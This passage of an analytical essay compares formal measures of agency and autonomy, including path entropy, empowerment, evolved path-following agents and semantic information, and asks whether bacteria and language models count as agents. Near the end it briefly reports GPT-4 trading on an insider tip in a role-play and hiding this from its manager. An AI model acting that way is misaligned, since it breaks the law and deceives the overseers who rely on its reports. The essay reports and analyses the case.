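Another way to avoid Kappen's objection is to count paths instead of using their probabilities. In *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, Mann and Garnett (2014) treat every available future path as equally likely, so a door that leads to four further options gets four times the probability of a door that leads to one. The number of available paths depends on the current position, so Kappen's sum doesn't apply. However, the equal probabilities are an assumption about an observer's ignorance and no longer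 come from the system's physics.

### The relative-entropy repair

Shrinking the time steps towards zero makes matters worse, because the path entropy then diverges. Kappen considers a repair, which is to compare the system's paths with those of a reference system that has the same noise but a different drift (the part of the motion that isn't random). The relative entropy between the two is

$$K(x_0) = \frac{1}{2}\left\langle \int_0^T u(t,x_t)^{\mathsf T}\,\nu(t,x_t)^{-1}\,u(t,x_t)\,dt \right\rangle$$

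where $u$ is the difference between the two drifts. If the drifts differ by 2 units for three seconds and the noise has a variance of 1 per second, $K$ is 6 nats. Engineers use the same expression for the cost of steering a system away from what it would otherwise do. It can depend on the starting state, so it can produce a force.

However, the value of $K$ depends on the reference system, and Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify one. The relative entropy is lowest when the system moves just as the reference does, so choosing a reference that tends to hold the pole upright would give the cart a goal.

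### Many futures and no control over them

If the noise varies from place to place, Kappen's formula gives a force that pushes the system towards the noisier places. Doubling the size of the random kicks adds one bit of entropy per step, so the force would push a walker in a corridor towards the end with the stronger gusts.

Unlike path entropy, empowerment excludes any uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the system's actions are known. On the windy grid with a gust at every walk, there are 3.70 bits of uncertainty about where the walker will land, but its empowerment is zero. Path entropy includes this uncertainty, so it can be high even for a leaf in a storm. It is therefore a poor measure of influence, even if it guides the cart well.

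*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of the force without this defect. In this "kicked" version, the system chooses only its first action, and only the variety caused by that action counts. With a torque limit of one newton-metre and a horizon of half a second, it raised a pendulum in about 10 seconds and kept it up, while ordinary empowerment took about 13 seconds to raise it. So a system can raise a pendulum without getting credit for random variety. The upright position is attractive because small actions there have large effects.

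### Where the competence comes from

The controllers in these demonstrations relied heavily on physics that the researchers supplied. Tiomkin and colleagues say that theirs starts with the equations of the system, although they expect that it could estimate them from data. Wissner-Gross and Freer's cart responds to a force that a computer works out from the cart's physics. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) observed that nothing in the particles themselves would make them obey such a force, and that "the researchers just imposed that property". Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents might sample futures from a learned model of the world, in which case much of the competence would lie in the model.

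In a thought experiment, the cart's drive and its model can be changed separately. Setting $T_c$ to zero would leave the model, the motor and the horizon intact, but the cart would not use them to balance the pole, which would just hang there. Suppose instead that $T_c$ stayed the same but gravity were reversed in the virtual futures. The hanging position would be the precarious one in those futures, and the cart would probably work just as hard to keep the pole down. The first change removes the drive and the second ruins the skill, which is the pattern of a double dissociation in a single system. Causal path entropy doesn't reflect either change, because it describes the paths open to the system and not how the system uses them.

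Hornischer and colleagues blur this distinction by calling the strength of the force "cognitive competence", although it is closer to drive. In their simulations of up to 800 discs, randomly scattered discs formed chains, then a labyrinth, then a pattern of cells as the virtual paths got longer. They attribute these patterns to intelligent responses. *Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025) shows that chains, at least, can form without foresight. Its agents move at random on a grid and stop when they touch at least two others. They need to fill only about 46 per cent of the grid before a connected cluster spans it, compared with about 59 per cent for agents placed at random and left alone. Andrecut attributes the difference to an attractive entropic force, although agents that stop when they touch others would tend to clump anyway. Either way, a striking pattern among many agents is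 weak evidence that they look ahead. The balancing cart is better evidence, since moving at random would be unlikely to keep a pole up.

### Occupying the future

The *maximum occupancy principle* makes the variety of a system's own actions the aim of behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent chooses its policy $\pi$ to maximise

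$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\alpha\,H(A\mid s_t) + \beta\,H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how varied their consequences are. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each entropy counts, and $\gamma$, which is less than 1, makes the distant future count for less. Food and safety have value only because they keep the agent alive. A dead agent has only one action, staying dead, so it receives no further reward.

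Suppose an agent has two safe actions at every step, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. It earns one bit per step, for a discounted total of 10 bits. Now suppose it is on a ledge, where one action takes it back to safety and the other is fatal. The best policy weights each action by 2 to the power of the discounted value of what follows, which is $2^9 = 512$ for stepping back and $2^0 = 1$ for stepping off. The agent therefore steps off about once in 513 times. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.5 raises this to one time in three, because the agent is cautious only to the extent that it values future steps.

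Kappen's objection does not apply to this principle because the number of available actions varies from state to state. That variation would no longer matter if action entropy were scored relative to a uniform choice among the available actions. A living agent that picks at random from nine actions would score $\log 9 - \log 9 = 0$, the same as a dead one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the best policy would then be a random walk, whatever the danger.

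The weight $\beta$ determines how the agent responds to noise. In a world of four rooms, one of which moved the agent at random whatever it did, agents with a higher $\beta$ spent more time in the noisy room. More far-sighted agents spent less time there because they couldn't reliably get food. A negative $\beta$ penalises unpredictable results, which brings the principle close to empowerment.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested a cart and pole. Their agent kept the pole up but swung it constantly from side to side. It was not told to balance the pole, but the researchers counted it as dead if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees, which is close to giving it a goal. The agent also started with the equations of the cart. Their simulated four-legged robot had no such model and learned by trial and error to steady itself, walk and sometimes jump, so its competence came from training.

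*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) argues that entropy maximisation yields lifelike behaviour only under the constraint that the agent goes on existing. When a real organism dies, its matter spreads into its surroundings, which is a state of higher entropy, so an agent that wanted only entropy should find death attractive. With $\beta$ at zero, only the variety of actions counts and a dead agent takes none, but this gives the agent a reason to avoid death only if someone has already decided which events are its actions. That decision is the constraint Kiefer has in mind, and the simulated agents avoided death because of where the researchers drew the line between agent and world.

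### Equal survival, different behaviour

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared their agents with agents rewarded for every step they stayed alive. In one world, a mouse had to lure a cat around an obstacle to reach some food. The occupancy-seeking mouse went clockwise about half the time, while the reward-seeking mouse did so in up to 90 per cent of its circuits. The researchers matched the average lifetimes of the two mice by making the reward-seeker take some of its actions at random. It would presumably have lived longer without those random actions, so the two mice probably differed in capability even though they performed equally well.

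*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares occupancy-seeking agents with active-inference agents, which seek preferred states and try to reduce their uncertainty. The agents lived on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners, and could tell whether a source held food only by standing on it. At one setting, the two kinds of agent had similar lifespans, and their choices of action were similarly random, as measured by entropy. But the occupancy-seekers travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, and the active-inference agents only 3.8 times, because they mostly stayed close to one source. Both kinds had the same body and the same world, so their empowerment in any given state was also the same.

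## Evolved path-followers that succeed equally and differ in autonomy

Self-determination concerns where a system's behaviour comes from, whereas empowerment and causal path entropy concern what could follow from its present state. In *Autonomy* (2008), Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost proposed a way to measure self-determination in bits. Larissa Albantakis later applied versions of their measures, along with several others, to simulated agents that had evolved to follow a path. Agents that all completed the task differed a great deal in autonomy, and which agents had the most depended on the measure.

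### Two controllers that alternate

The 2008 proposal starts by dividing the world into a system and its environment. The measure $A^*$ ("A-star") is the information that the system's present state $S_t$ carries about its next state. $A_m$ is the same information after conditioning on the last $m$ states of the environment:

$$A^* = I(S_{t+1};S_t), \qquad A_m = I(S_{t+1};S_t \mid E_t,\dots,E_{t-m+1})$$

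Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, explain the difference by what each measure attributes to the system. $A^*$ attributes every regularity in the system's history to the system, while $A_m$ attributes whatever can be predicted from the environment to the environment, and only the rest to the system.

Two controllers could both steer left, right, left, right, one by copying an outside clock that alternates between "left" and "right", and the other by flipping an internal bit. An observer who doesn't know where a controller is in its cycle has one bit of uncertainty about its next move, and seeing its present move removes that uncertainty, so $A^*$ is 1 bit for both. If the observer already knows what the clock shows, the copier's present move adds no information about its next one, so its $A_m$ is 0 bits. The flipper's $A_m$ is 1 bit,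 provided that nothing in its surroundings reveals its internal bit.

That condition often fails. Suppose the flipper steers a robot whose position shows which way it last went. The position is part of the environment, so the environment's history is enough to predict the next move. $A_m$ falls to 0 bits, although nothing outside the flipper drives its moves. According to *Autonomy*, $A_m$ works well for systems that cannot influence their environment, while $A^*$ is the better choice for systems that fully control it. Most agents are in between, and a record of their behaviour may not show whether the agent or the environment caused a correlation.

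Interventions can show whether one move affects the next, and they give a causal version of each measure. Forcing the copier to steer left makes no difference to its next move, which still depends on the clock, so it scores 0 bits. Forcing the flipper to steer left makes it steer right next, wherever the robot is, so it scores 1 bit.

Even with interventions, there is no fair way to divide the credit between a system and its environment when they act jointly. A controller might keep its direction when a randomly flickering lamp is off and reverse it when the lamp is on. Its present direction alone gives no information about its next one, so $A^*$ is 0 bits. The lamp alone gives none either, but the two together determine the next direction completely, so $A_1$ is 1 bit.

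The scores also depend on where we draw the system's boundary. If the boundary includes the clock, the copier and the clock together determine their own next state, and the combined system has an $A_m$ of 1 bit. Krakauer and colleagues show that enlarging a system can never lower its $A^*$ or its $A_m$. They therefore suggest enlarging it until the scores stop rising, and treating the result as the individual.

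### Closure, integration and the causes of an action

Other measures of autonomy pick out different features of the same two controllers. Informational closure depends on the flow of new information from the environment into the system:

$$J = I(S_{t+1};E_t \mid S_t)$$

A system is closed if $J$ is zero, which means that its own state already predicts what the environment will do to it. A closed system can still be entirely under outside control. The copier follows the clock, but it is closed because the clock is regular and each move predicts the next. Replacing the clock with a fair coin flipped at every step would raise $J$ to 1 bit.

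The flipper is closed too, but only because it ignores its surroundings. Subtracting $A_m$ from $A^*$ distinguishes the two cases. The difference, called non-trivial informational closure, is 1 bit for the copier and 0 bits for the flipper. Researchers use it to estimate how far a system models its environment, and the copier contains a very small model of a clock.

Integrated information, written $\Phi$, comes from a theory of consciousness. It measures how far the units of a network constrain one another's past and future states beyond what the parts do separately. Roughly, the calculation tries every way of dividing the network in two, replaces the connections in one direction across the division with noise, and finds the division where this makes the least difference. If two units copy each other, cutting either direction makes a difference, so $\Phi$ is above zero. If one unit feeds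 another and gets nothing back, a cut in the return direction makes no difference, so $\Phi$ is zero. It is also zero for any feed-forward network, however large, because signals travel only one way. The flipper scores zero too, because a single bit cannot be divided.

The last measure concerns actions. It asks what share of an action's causes lies in the hidden units, the ones that are neither sensors nor motors. For an action $y$ and a possible cause $x$ one step earlier, the strength of the causal link is

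$$\alpha(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p_{\text{cut}}(x \mid y)}$$

where the lower probability is the one that would hold if the link were cut. When the copier steers left, the probability that its sensor read "left" rises from a half to 1. That is a strength of 1 bit, all of it in the sensor, so the copier's hidden-unit share is 0 per cent. The flipper's is 100 per cent. If several units cause an action together, the method divides the credit with Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join.

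The calculation goes back only one step, so a copier that passed the clock's signal through a hidden unit would also score 100 per cent. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) deals with this by tracing the causes of the causes further back.

### Ninety-seven agents that complete the path

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared these measures on agents controlled by small networks of on-off units, called Markov brains. The networks in the study had four or five sensors, three motor units and at most four hidden units. Mutation and selection shape both a network's wiring and the logical rule each unit follows, so separate runs can produce very different networks for the same task.

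Each agent had to follow a path on which a symbol marked every 45-degree turn. It earned points for each location it visited on the path and lost a quarter of a point for each step off the path. If it reached the goal before time ran out, the remaining time counted towards its score. In the easiest condition, one symbol always meant left and the other always meant right. In a harder condition, the meanings changed at random from trial to trial, so an agent did best if it learned the current meanings and remembered them. The hardest condition used four symbols whose meanings changed in the same way.

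Albantakis ran evolution 50 times in each condition, for 50,000 generations in the easiest and 150,000 in the other two. She took one agent from the last generation of each run and analysed the 97 that completed every path. All 97 also completed two paths that were not used during evolution.

| Condition | Agents that completed every path | Hidden units in use (average) | $A_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
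| Two symbols, fixed meaning | 50 of 50 | 1.9 | near 0 bits |
| Two symbols, changing meaning | 31 of 50 | 3.4 | about 1 bit |
| Four symbols, changing meaning | 16 of 50 | 3.4 | about 1 bit |

$A_4$ is $A_m$ with the environment replaced by the agent's last four sensor readings. It barely varied among agents in the same condition, which its formula may explain. These networks are deterministic, so an agent's next state follows exactly from its present state and its sensor readings. $A_4$ then reduces to the uncertainty about the hidden and motor units that remains given the last four readings. This is zero for an agent that only reacts to recent readings and about one bit for an agent that learned some time ago which symbol means left, however its wiring stores that fact.

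The hardest condition did not require more than one bit, since none of the 16 successful agents used both of the sensors that distinguish the four symbols, and two used neither. They presumably found their way by trying directions and detecting when they left the path, which takes longer.

Albantakis computed the causal version of $A_4$ by setting the units and sensors to every possible combination of states, including ones that never occur on the path. The causal scores were again higher in the two conditions with changing symbols, but they also varied widely within each condition, while the observed scores hardly did. The correlation between the causal and observed scores was 0.70, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Most of that correlation probably reflects the difference between conditions rather than differences between individual agents.

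The share of an action's causes that lay in hidden units also varied widely in all three conditions, and it didn't correlate with any other measure of autonomy. Integrated information depended mostly on how the units were wired. It was zero by definition for agents with only feed-forward connections, and such agents completed every path in all three conditions. In the condition with two changing symbols, for instance, one successful agent had only feed-forward connections, while another had all four hidden units connected in loops.

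The "feed-forward" agents were not strictly feed-forward, because all 97 agents had at least one hidden unit that fed back into itself. Such a unit can store a bit, so the agents with zero integrated information could still remember things.

### Equal success and unequal autonomy

The experiment supports separating autonomy from capability when autonomy is measured by intervention, by hidden-unit share or by integrated information. If an agent completed every path in a given condition, you can infer little from that about how much of its behaviour comes from within. The experiment does not support the same separation for observed $A_4$, which varied with what the task required and was nearly always about the same for two agents that succeeded at the same task.

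The result would be stronger if the agents had been equally fast. Albantakis counted an agent as successful if it reached the end of every path, but an agent could also do that by trial and error, taking extra steps. Autonomy might therefore still be related to speed among the successful agents. The comparison also leaves out every agent that failed, so it cannot provide the other half of a double dissociation.

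An older experiment, reported in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014), comes closer to equal performance. Agents played a game in which they had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. In the easiest version, 13 of 50 runs ended with an agent that made no mistakes in 128 trials. Seven of these agents had zero integrated information and six had some. In one run, integrated information rose at first, then dropped back to zero in the same generation that the score jumped.

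The measures do not all rank the path-following agents in the same order. Albantakis illustrates this with three networks. The first, from the condition with two changing symbols, scored high on the causal version of $A_4$, hidden-unit share and integrated information. The second, from the easiest condition, had a high hidden-unit share but a low causal $A_4$ and no integrated information. In the third, also from the easiest condition, hidden units contributed little to the actions, but causal $A_4$ was intermediate.

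These scores are compatible, because a network can largely determine its own internal states while its sensors determine what it does, much as a person can be lost in thought while walking along a pavement. Albantakis separates the measures into those that measure how far a system determines its own states, those that measure how far it forms a unit separate from its surroundings, and the hidden-unit share, which measures whether its actions come from within. Saying that one agent is more autonomous than another therefore has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies which of these they mean.

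Even the choice between observing agents and intervening on them can reverse a ranking. Albantakis used a method based on data compression to measure how varied the agents' activity was. When she disturbed the networks and held their sensors fixed, the conditions ranked in the opposite order from the one she found in recorded activity. She concludes that in the easiest condition nearly all of the variety came from the environment. In the others, the agents could have behaved in more complex ways than the task required.

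### When integration rises with success

Earlier studies seemed to show autonomy and capability rising together. In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011), agents evolved to cross a maze of parallel walls, each with one door. A signal in the doorway told the agent whether the next door was to the right, but it disappeared once the agent moved on, so the best navigators had to remember it. After about 50,000 generations in each of 64 runs, integrated information had a rank correlation of 0.937 with success in the maze. The next best of the six measures reached 0.784. The essay *Consciousness* describes such results as a "monotonic relationship" between integrated information and adaptation, meaning that better-adapted agents have more integrated information.

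In *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) repeated the experiment with 126 new evolutionary histories. They found a looser link between integrated information and success, with a correlation of 0.79. Within single histories, the correlation averaged 0.69 but varied widely. In their plots, each level of success required a minimum amount of integrated information, and this minimum rose with success. The plots showed no maximum, so agents could have much more integrated information than they needed without doing any better.

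Joshi and colleagues also checked that selection for success kept integration up. After 45,000 generations, they began choosing parents at random. Within 1,000 generations, the agents had lost nearly all their skill, and the integrated information associated with the fittest had fallen to 0.12 bits, compared with an earlier maximum of 1.57.

The 2014 study of falling blocks suggests that the need for memory explains much of this. Its four tasks required increasing amounts of memory, and the agents evolved the least integration in the first and the most in the last. The average correlation between integrated information and success over the course of a run rose from 0.11 in the easiest task to 0.50 in the hardest. Disabling one of the two sensors in the easiest task, which forced the agents to rely on memory, also produced more integrated networks. *How cognitive and environmental constraints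 influence the reliability of simulated animats* reports a related pattern in groups, with less integrated information in agents whose success had not depended on other agents.

These findings are compatible with equally successful path-followers differing in autonomy, because the studies sampled different agents. The maze correlation includes runs in which agents had developed memory and runs in which they had not. Albantakis compared only agents that had already succeeded, which can hide a link that holds across a wider range of agents.

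The studies also defined integrated information differently. The maze studies calculated an earlier form of it from the activity of the whole network, and Edlund and colleagues report that the most integrated part usually consisted only of sensors and motors. In the later experiments, sensors and motors could not belong to that part. A correlation of 0.937 for one measure is therefore limited evidence about the other.

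The minimum level of integration that Joshi and colleagues found is the best argument against fully separating integration from capability. If every level of skill demands a certain amount of integration, a very capable agent must have some. But the minimum probably reflects the small size of the networks. With only four hidden units, loops are an efficient way to store and combine information. In the hardest block task, every agent that scored above 90 per cent had some integrated information, and the best score without any was 89.8 per cent. Albantakis and colleagues point out that a network with no integration could solve any task in principle, given enough units and enough time. Integration therefore looks like an efficient way to achieve competence under tight limits, not a necessary part of competence.

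### Whether a remembered fact counts

The one bit that $A_4$ detects in the path-followers is probably which symbol means left, a fact about the outside world that the agents picked up earlier in the same trial. If autonomy means freedom from outside control, it seems odd to give an agent credit for information that came from outside.

Conditioning on a longer history could remove the credit, because an observer with enough past readings could work out what the agent had learned, and the bit would disappear. But Albantakis notes that for a large enough $m$, $A_m$ may capture only random noise within the system. An agent that once tossed an internal coin and always turned left or right according to the result would keep its bit however far back the observer looked, while an agent that acted on something it had learned would lose it. By that standard, people who act on a book they read last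 year are controlled by the book, and would be more autonomous if they had chosen at random.

Albantakis thinks that memory gives an agent autonomy from its immediate surroundings and should not be discounted altogether. This is persuasive for short histories, since an agent that can act on what happened ten steps ago depends less on what is in front of it now. Bertschinger (2009), in *Autonomy*, a short summary of his work on the subject, also reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. However, counting memory as autonomy makes the measure depend on an arbitrary choice of $m$. It also ties autonomy to competence wherever a task requires memory, which is why $A_4$ distinguished clearly between the conditions but poorly between the agents.

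### Whether wiring matters if behaviour is the same

Someone who cares only about what agents do may see no reason to care about their loops. If two agents behave identically in every situation, calling one more autonomous seems to describe only how it is built.

Some of the wiring differences in these experiments show in behaviour. The copier and the flipper behave identically while the clock runs, but if it stops, the copier gets stuck and the flipper carries on. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) describes diverse strategies among the 13 perfect block-catchers, which also differed in logic and wiring. Among all the perfect agents that appeared at any point in the easiest task, the 2014 study found 332 patterns of behaviour in those with integrated information and 44 in those without. These agents scored equally but behaved differently, so the usual objection doesn't quite apply to them.

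It does apply to integrated information in general. If a feed-forward network with enough units can do whatever a looped one does, there will be pairs of agents that behave identically even though one has high $\Phi$ and the other has none. Albantakis accepts this consequence and argues that autonomy should depend on a system's mechanisms. She also argues that causal structure is needed to decide whether something is one system or several. Two unconnected networks in one box can get about the same closure score as a single network, but their joint integrated information is zero.

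That is a good reason to use wiring when deciding what the system is, but a weaker reason to call the result agency. A difference in $\Phi$ that could not affect behaviour in any situation would not change what the agent can influence, which goals explain its behaviour or what anyone should expect from it. People interested in consciousness may still care about such a difference. The causal version of $A_m$ is more useful than $\Phi$ for studying whether agency can vary while capability stays fixed, because it at least measures how much a system's own states determine what it does next.

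### From four hidden units to larger systems

Feed-forward networks have zero integrated information whatever their size, and Albantakis observes that artificial networks of this kind have reached superhuman performance. If integrated information is the measure of autonomy, highly capable systems without autonomy already exist.

The other findings are harder to extend. The path-followers had fixed networks that didn't learn during their lives, and they did nothing to maintain themselves, though many biologists consider self-maintenance essential to autonomy. The networks were also small enough to make the calculations possible. Causal measures require the full table of how a network moves from each state to the next, and each added on-off unit doubles the table's length. The number of ways to divide a network grows even faster, from 877 for seven units to 115,975 for ten. Edlund and colleagues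 could calculate their version of integrated information for networks of up to 18 units.

Real bodies and most artificial networks also have continuous states, which makes their $A^*$ values hard to compare. Martius and Olbrich (2018), in *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, show that the information a continuous system's past carries about its future depends on how finely one measures it. In a deterministic system, this information grows without limit as the measurement gets finer. If the system's motion settles onto a two-dimensional surface, halving the width of the measuring grid's cells adds about two bits, so better instruments alone could double a robot's measured $A^*$. Systems can be compared only at an agreed resolution, or after separating the part of the measure that depends on resolution from the part that doesn't.

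In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) tracked agents as they learned by trial and error, a step towards studying larger systems. Some agents collected food on a grid, and others had to memorise and repeat a sequence of actions. The researchers divided the information about an agent's next internal state into parts that came from its memory, its observations, or the two together. Some of these parts correlated strongly with the reward the agents earned. But training changes skill and internal organisation at the same time, as evolution did in the maze. A closer counterpart to the path-follower experiment would be to train many such agents to the same reward and compare their autonomy.

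## A food-seeking organism that is autonomous without much intelligence

The path-followers succeeded equally and differed in autonomy, but none of them had to keep itself alive. A bacterium does, and it may be the reverse of the chess program, in that it acts for itself without being good at much. Testing this requires a measure of agency on which a simple organism could do well. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, suggest treating a system as an agent to the degree that it has *semantic information*, which they define as the information about its surroundings that it needs to keep existing.

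### Scrambling what a system knows

The method has six steps:

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment. Choose a period of time $\tau$ and the probability of each starting state.
2. Choose a measure of viability, meaning how well the system keeps itself in existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of its entropy, $V = -H(X_\tau)$, where $X_\tau$ is the system's state at the end of the period.
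3. Let the system run and note its viability at the end.
4. Start again with the same mix of systems and environments, but pair them at random, so that the system's state carries no information about its surroundings. Let it run.
5. Subtract the second viability from the first. The difference, $\Delta V$, is the value of the information.
6. Repeat with partial scrambles, each of which stops the system from telling certain states of the environment apart. Find the one that destroys the most information without changing viability. The information that remains is the semantic information.

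Entropy can serve as a proxy for survival because a system has far more dead states than living ones. By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* cell outnumber those that make a living cell by a factor of about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$. A system that could be in almost any state is therefore almost certainly dead. But low entropy doesn't imply life, since a fossil has low entropy too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so the measure would not register one turning into the other.

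Moving rocks between fields hardly changes how many crumble within a year, so a rock's information about its field has almost no value. But if someone moved birds to random forests after they had hidden food for the winter, more of them would die because they couldn't find their stores.

### Five places to look for food

Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated an agent in a row of five places, one of which holds food. The agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is. It walks towards the food and eats as soon as it is within one place of it. After five steps without food, the agent dies, which adds 100 bits to its entropy.

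The agent starts with $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits of information about the food. But it can reach food in any of the three middle places without moving, so it doesn't need to tell these apart. It only needs to know whether the food is near, at the left end or at the right end, with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. That takes 1.37 bits, which is its semantic information. The other 0.95 bits make no difference to its survival.

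Scrambling all the information lowers the agent's viability by 22.1 bits, mostly through starvation. The agent now walks towards a random place, and 24 per cent of the time the food is at one end while the agent stays in the middle or heads for the other end. At 100 bits per death, that would be a loss of about 24 bits.

The toy agent is not intelligent, since it never revises its belief about the food and has only one task. Stockfish is far more capable but is less of an agent by this measure, because feeding it the wrong positions would make it lose games without harming the program.

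As with empowerment, it follows from the definitions that semantic information and capability can change separately. If food appeared only in the three middle places, the agent would need no information to survive, so its semantic information would be zero, although it would be just as good at walking to a target. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also imagine a system with one bit about the location of food and 1,000 bits that don't affect its survival. Those 1,000 bits might make it an excellent chess player, but its semantic information would still be one bit.

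A twin of the toy agent walks away from where it knows the food is. It also has 1.37 bits of semantic information, but their value is −13.7 bits, because the twin sometimes reaches the food by accident when its information is scrambled. An agent that succeeds and one that fails can therefore have the same amount of semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open whether the amount or the value is the better guide to agency. Using the amount would make the twins equally agents, which seems odd when one of them avoids its food, while using the value would make agency depend on success.

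The same method works for information that a system gathers while it operates. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applied it to a simulated forager with a sensor. Removing some of the sensor's information did not affect the forager's ability to persist, but below a threshold every further bit lost reduced it. *The Physics of Life* (2025) discusses possible experiments with a flow reactor and with synthetic cells. *E. coli* takes in 0.01 bits per second, and a similar experiment might show how much of that matters to its survival.

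### Where the agent ends

The first step of the method assumes we already know where the system ends and its environment begins. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that $n$ recorded variables can be divided between system and environment in $2^n - 2$ ways. For ten variables, that is 1,022 ways. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the division with the most semantic information, which might even detect agents automatically, but they leave this for future work.

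Krakauer and colleagues treat an individual as anything that carries information from its past into its future, regardless of what it needs to survive. The 2020 version of their theory distinguishes three forms. The first is an organism, whose own state predicts its next one well, which gives it a high $A^*$. The second is a colonial individual, such as a community of microbes, which depends more on continuing interaction with its environment and for which $A_m$ is the better measure. In the third form, outside conditions mostly determine the structure, as when a temperature gradient produces a vortex in a fluid. Individuals can be nested, so an ant and its colony both count as individuals.

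Krakauer and colleagues concede that their earlier procedure, which enlarges the system until its scores stop rising, cannot locate the system's boundary precisely. Locating it precisely would require a penalty on the system's size, which they do not specify.

Boundaries may also shift over time. *Community First Theory* reports that early on, 97 per cent of dividing cells of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, were strongly coupled to their siblings. By the time there were eight cells, a cell's own state effectively determined its future in 27 per cent of cases. Some of the coupling returned before the next division.

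Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, starts from patterns that extend through both space and time. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, a small pattern known as a glider crawls across the grid. Methods that examine one moment at a time can pick out gliders, but if two of them collide, these methods can't determine whether a glider that emerges is one of the originals. Biehl avoids this by evaluating a pattern's whole history at once. A pattern $x$ is an entity if every part of it makes the rest more probable. To test this, he splits the pattern into parts $x_b$, calculates

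$$\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{\prod_b p(x_b)}$$

and takes the lowest value over all possible splits. If two cells are each on a quarter of the time, but always together, the pattern "both on" scores $\log_2(0.25/0.0625) = 2$ bits. If they switch on independently, it scores zero.

This test suits organisms because whole organisms are much more common than half organisms. But soap bubbles also pass, so the test can only identify possible agents. Biehl defines action and perception for entities that pass, but not goals. His definitions cover the Game of Life, although his worked examples have only two on-off variables.

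### The enactive conditions

Enactive theorists, who explain the mind by the way living things sustain themselves, think that an agent's boundary and its goals have the same origin. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) argues that an agent must be an individual, the source of its activity, and guided by norms of its own. These are the three conditions on which *E. coli* did well and Stockfish did badly. A cell makes itself an individual by producing its own membrane. Failure is possible only where there are norms, so a bacterium can fail to find food, but nothing a planet does under gravity counts as failure.

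They apply the conditions to particular interactions:

| Interaction | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

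The second condition, that a system is the source of its activity, is the hardest to define. Barandiaran and colleagues propose that an agent *modulates* its interaction with the world, as a cliff diver does by jumping, but they admit that this account is incomplete. A system can be the source of its activity without supplying the energy, as when a gliding bird uses the wind's. Statistical influence doesn't show whether a system is the source, because a diver moves through the air much like someone who fell.

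Their full definition describes an agent as a network of processes that depend on one another and would each run down in isolation. The network must also adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help sustain it. The food-avoiding twin fails this requirement because its movements kill it. The food-seeking twin does better but may not qualify either, because nothing in the simulation produces or repairs it.

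### Bacteria and language models

None of these conditions requires much intelligence. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) counts bacteria, plants and even protocells (simple precursors of living cells) as agents, though he describes them as "a long way from holding genuine intentions". A protocell may do little more than control what passes through its membrane. Hafez and colleagues also allow agency without intelligence, but their definition attributes it to current AI.

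A language model on its own probably doesn't meet the enactive conditions for agency, however capable it is. Barandiaran and colleagues observe that robots usually count as agents only because an observer or designer gives them an identity and a standard of performance. The same seems true of a language model. Its developers decide what counts as the model, other people keep the servers running, and the text it writes doesn't help maintain its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

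A language model can behave as though it had goals. In one experiment, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that this doesn't show the model had a deceptive objective of its own, because the prompt supplied the role and the objective, though such behaviour can still do harm. The argument is about deception, but it fits the enactive distinction between following a norm and having one.

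The enactive conditions don't rule out artificial agents. Barandiaran and colleagues regard being alive as sufficient but not necessary for agency, and they allow that habits or patterns of brain activity might sustain themselves in the required way. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the enactive approach can show that some systems that include humans are autonomous agents. An AI company might therefore qualify as an agent even if its model does not, since customers' payments help keep the company going.

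Semantic information also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn and what period is considered. Scrambling a model's prompts for a day would leave its weights intact, but over several years a model that ignored its users would probably be replaced, so the information in the prompts would affect whether it continued to exist. An AI system that had to earn the money for its own servers would be closer to the bacterium.

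### Flames and storms

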